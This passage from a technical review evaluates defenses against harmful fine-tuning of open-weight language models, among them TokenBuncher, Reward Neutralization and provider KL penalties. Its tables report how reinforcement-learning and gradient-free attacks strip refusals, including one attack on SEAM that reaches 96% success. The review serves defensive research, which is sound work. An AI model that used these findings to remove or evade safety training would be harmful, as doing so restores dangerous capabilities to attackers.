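| The same, after adding some such prompts to the defense | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| An attack aimed at the low entropy itself | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| The same, against a version without the noise | 44.8% | 71.9% |

The noise therefore seems essential against an attacker who knows how the defense works. The unfamiliar prompts did the most damage to the full defense, and the repair required the defender to know what those prompts looked like. A large developer can collect a wide range of harmful prompts, as Feng and colleagues suggest, but cannot be sure that the collection covers every attacker's prompts.

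In a final test, Feng and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with some supervised training. This could restore harmful answers, but it also reduced the model's mathematical ability, especially when SEAM was added to the defense. After the standard attack failed, the defended Qwen2.5-7B still solved 68.8% of school math problems, down from 87.6%. The researchers acknowledge that the defense is no "silver bullet".

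### Reward Neutralization

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) uses a similar approach with a simpler target. A grader can reward parts of an ordinary refusal, such as an explanation of the danger or a list of legal alternatives. In one of Cao's examples, a model under attack still refused after ten steps but added general tips, which raised its harm score from 0 to 2 out of 10. Ten steps later, it complied and scored 9.

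Reward Neutralization trains the model to refuse briefly and in much the same way every time. The defender uses GRPO with a reward that is highest for a short refusal and lower for one that explains or elaborates. In Cao's notation, the aim is that for every harmful prompt $x$ and every attacker's reward $r_{\text{attack}}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\text{attack}}(x,y)\big]\approx\text{a low constant}$$

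However, GRPO learns from differences within a group, however small, so a low average is not enough. The rollouts must stay so alike throughout the attack that a grader can't separate them. A model that departs from its short refusal once in 10,000 tries would still do so two or three times in the 25,600 rollouts that Liu and colleagues generated for Llama-3-8B. The claim that no reward function can succeed is therefore too strong, because it holds only if the refusals are uniform.

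Cao trained three models with 60 to 80 prompts for each of two kinds of harm, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The attack and its evaluation used 20 new prompts for each kind. A reward model rated harm from 0 to 10:

| Model | Before the attack | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, defended | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
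| Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, defended | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, undefended | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B, defended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The defended models never scored above 2. Cao reports that unprotected models reached 7 to 9 within 50 steps, but only two of the three did. The unprotected Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.5 after 50 steps and passed 7 between steps 100 and 200. Its defended version rose from 0.1 to 2.0 between steps 50 and 200, so a longer attack might have raised its score further. The defense showed no sign of weakening on Ministral-8B.

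The scores may also be a poor measure of usable harm, since the evaluation used the same scoring criteria as the attack's reward. In an example from late in the attack, the undefended model's answer is repetitive and largely meaningless. The defended model answers the same request with nonsense ("As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved.") rather than a refusal. The training seems to have damaged both models. A low score for the defended model may partly reflect that damage, which would still hinder an attacker but is different from a stable refusal.

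The bigger limitation is that Cao trained the defense separately for each kind of harm and attacked it with prompts of the same kind. In GRP-Obliteration, one disinformation prompt was enough to weaken refusals across 44 categories, so protection against one kind of harm might not survive training on another. Cao did not test this. Cao also reports no results for ordinary tasks, so it is unclear whether a defended model would give curt refusals to harmless questions, such as those from a chemistry student.

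### Whether a provider's KL penalty would protect

A company that runs the training itself could require a KL penalty in every job. As noted earlier, a penalty weakened the attack by Liu and colleagues on Llama-3-8B but did not stop it:

| KL penalty | Attack success rate | Average harm rating (1 to 5) | Conversation rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.86% | 4.96 | 7.73 |
| Added to the loss | 94.07% | 4.91 | 7.50 |
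| Subtracted from the reward | 87.21% | 4.74 | 7.34 |

The attacks by Feng and colleagues also included a small KL penalty and succeeded. But Liu and colleagues studied what makes an attack strongest, and they report only one result for each form of the penalty. A provider could choose a much larger penalty coefficient $\beta$.

The formula for the ideal trained model shows what that would cost. Training multiplies the odds of a successful answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ when success scores 1 and failure scores 0. To hold a model that complies once in 1,000 tries to about 1%, the provider needs a $\beta$ of about 0.43. An honest customer's job gets the same treatment:

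| What the grader rewards | Before training | Ideal result with $\beta$ = 0.1 | Ideal result with $\beta$ = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.1% | 96% | 1% |
| A hard, harmless task | 1% | 99.6% | 9% |
| An easier, harmless task | 10% | Almost 100% | 53% |

The larger penalty stops the attack but also most of what the customer is paying for. As before, these values of $\beta$ don't carry over directly to GRPO. The provider would also have to keep the range of the scores fixed, since the penalty's strength is relative to them.

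A limit on total drift has the same problem. The model that Liu and colleagues attacked with reinforcement learning drifted less from the original than their supervised one did, even on harmful prompts. A limit loose enough for useful training could easily let such an attack through.

A strong penalty applied only to harmful prompts that the provider adds to each job might work better. Most customers don't need to change how a model refuses, so they would lose little. TokenBuncher does roughly the reverse, since it keeps the model close to its original behavior on ordinary prompts and retrains it on harmful ones. Liu and colleagues list constraints based on a reference model as a direction for research, but neither they nor Feng and colleagues tested a targeted penalty. Like TokenBuncher, this defense would depend on the provider's prompts resembling the attacker's. The provider would also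 need to control the loss, which it gives up when it lets customers write their own.

### Independent tests from 2026

As of early December 2026, TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization appear to have no published tests by anyone other than their creators. Outside groups, including Liu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, have tested the older defenses, although Feng's group was also promoting a rival method.

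The most thorough outside test used only supervised attacks. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses, including CTRAP and Booster, to four open models, then ran the same harmful fine-tuning for longer than usual at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some increases were tiny. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

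One exception was a defense called VAA, which kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, though that model was less capable to begin with. On the same model, CTRAP let harmfulness rise from 0.03 to 0.52 while general ability fell from 0.57 to 0.50, so its trap only partly worked. Each run used a single random seed, and the test left out RepNoise, T-Vaccine and SafeLoRA. It did include Vaccine, from which T-Vaccine derives. With Vaccine, Llama-2's harmfulness rose from 0.01 to 0.39 while its general ability improved.

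These results weaken the case that older defenses fail mainly because reinforcement learning generates its own text, since several of them also fail against fixed text if the attacker keeps training. The results also suggest testing TokenBuncher against longer attacks. The longest published attack on it that used only reinforcement learning lasted 500 steps. Feng and colleagues saw no further progress after about 80 steps, which is encouraging, but an attacker who has the weights can train for any length of time. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a paper from November on a newer supervised defense, acknowledges that the defense's protection may weaken when the harm differs from the defender's data or the attack is more aggressive.

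An attacker can also avoid fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested SEAM, which Feng and colleagues recommend combining with TokenBuncher. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that needs no gradient-based training raised the success rate from 0% to 96% on AdvBench and from 1% to 93% on HarmBench, nearly as high as on the undefended model. They counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. SEAM had only made the model harder to retrain, and the harmful knowledge from pretraining remained. The same is probably true of a model protected by TokenBuncher until someone tries to train it. Feng and colleagues report no test against such attacks.
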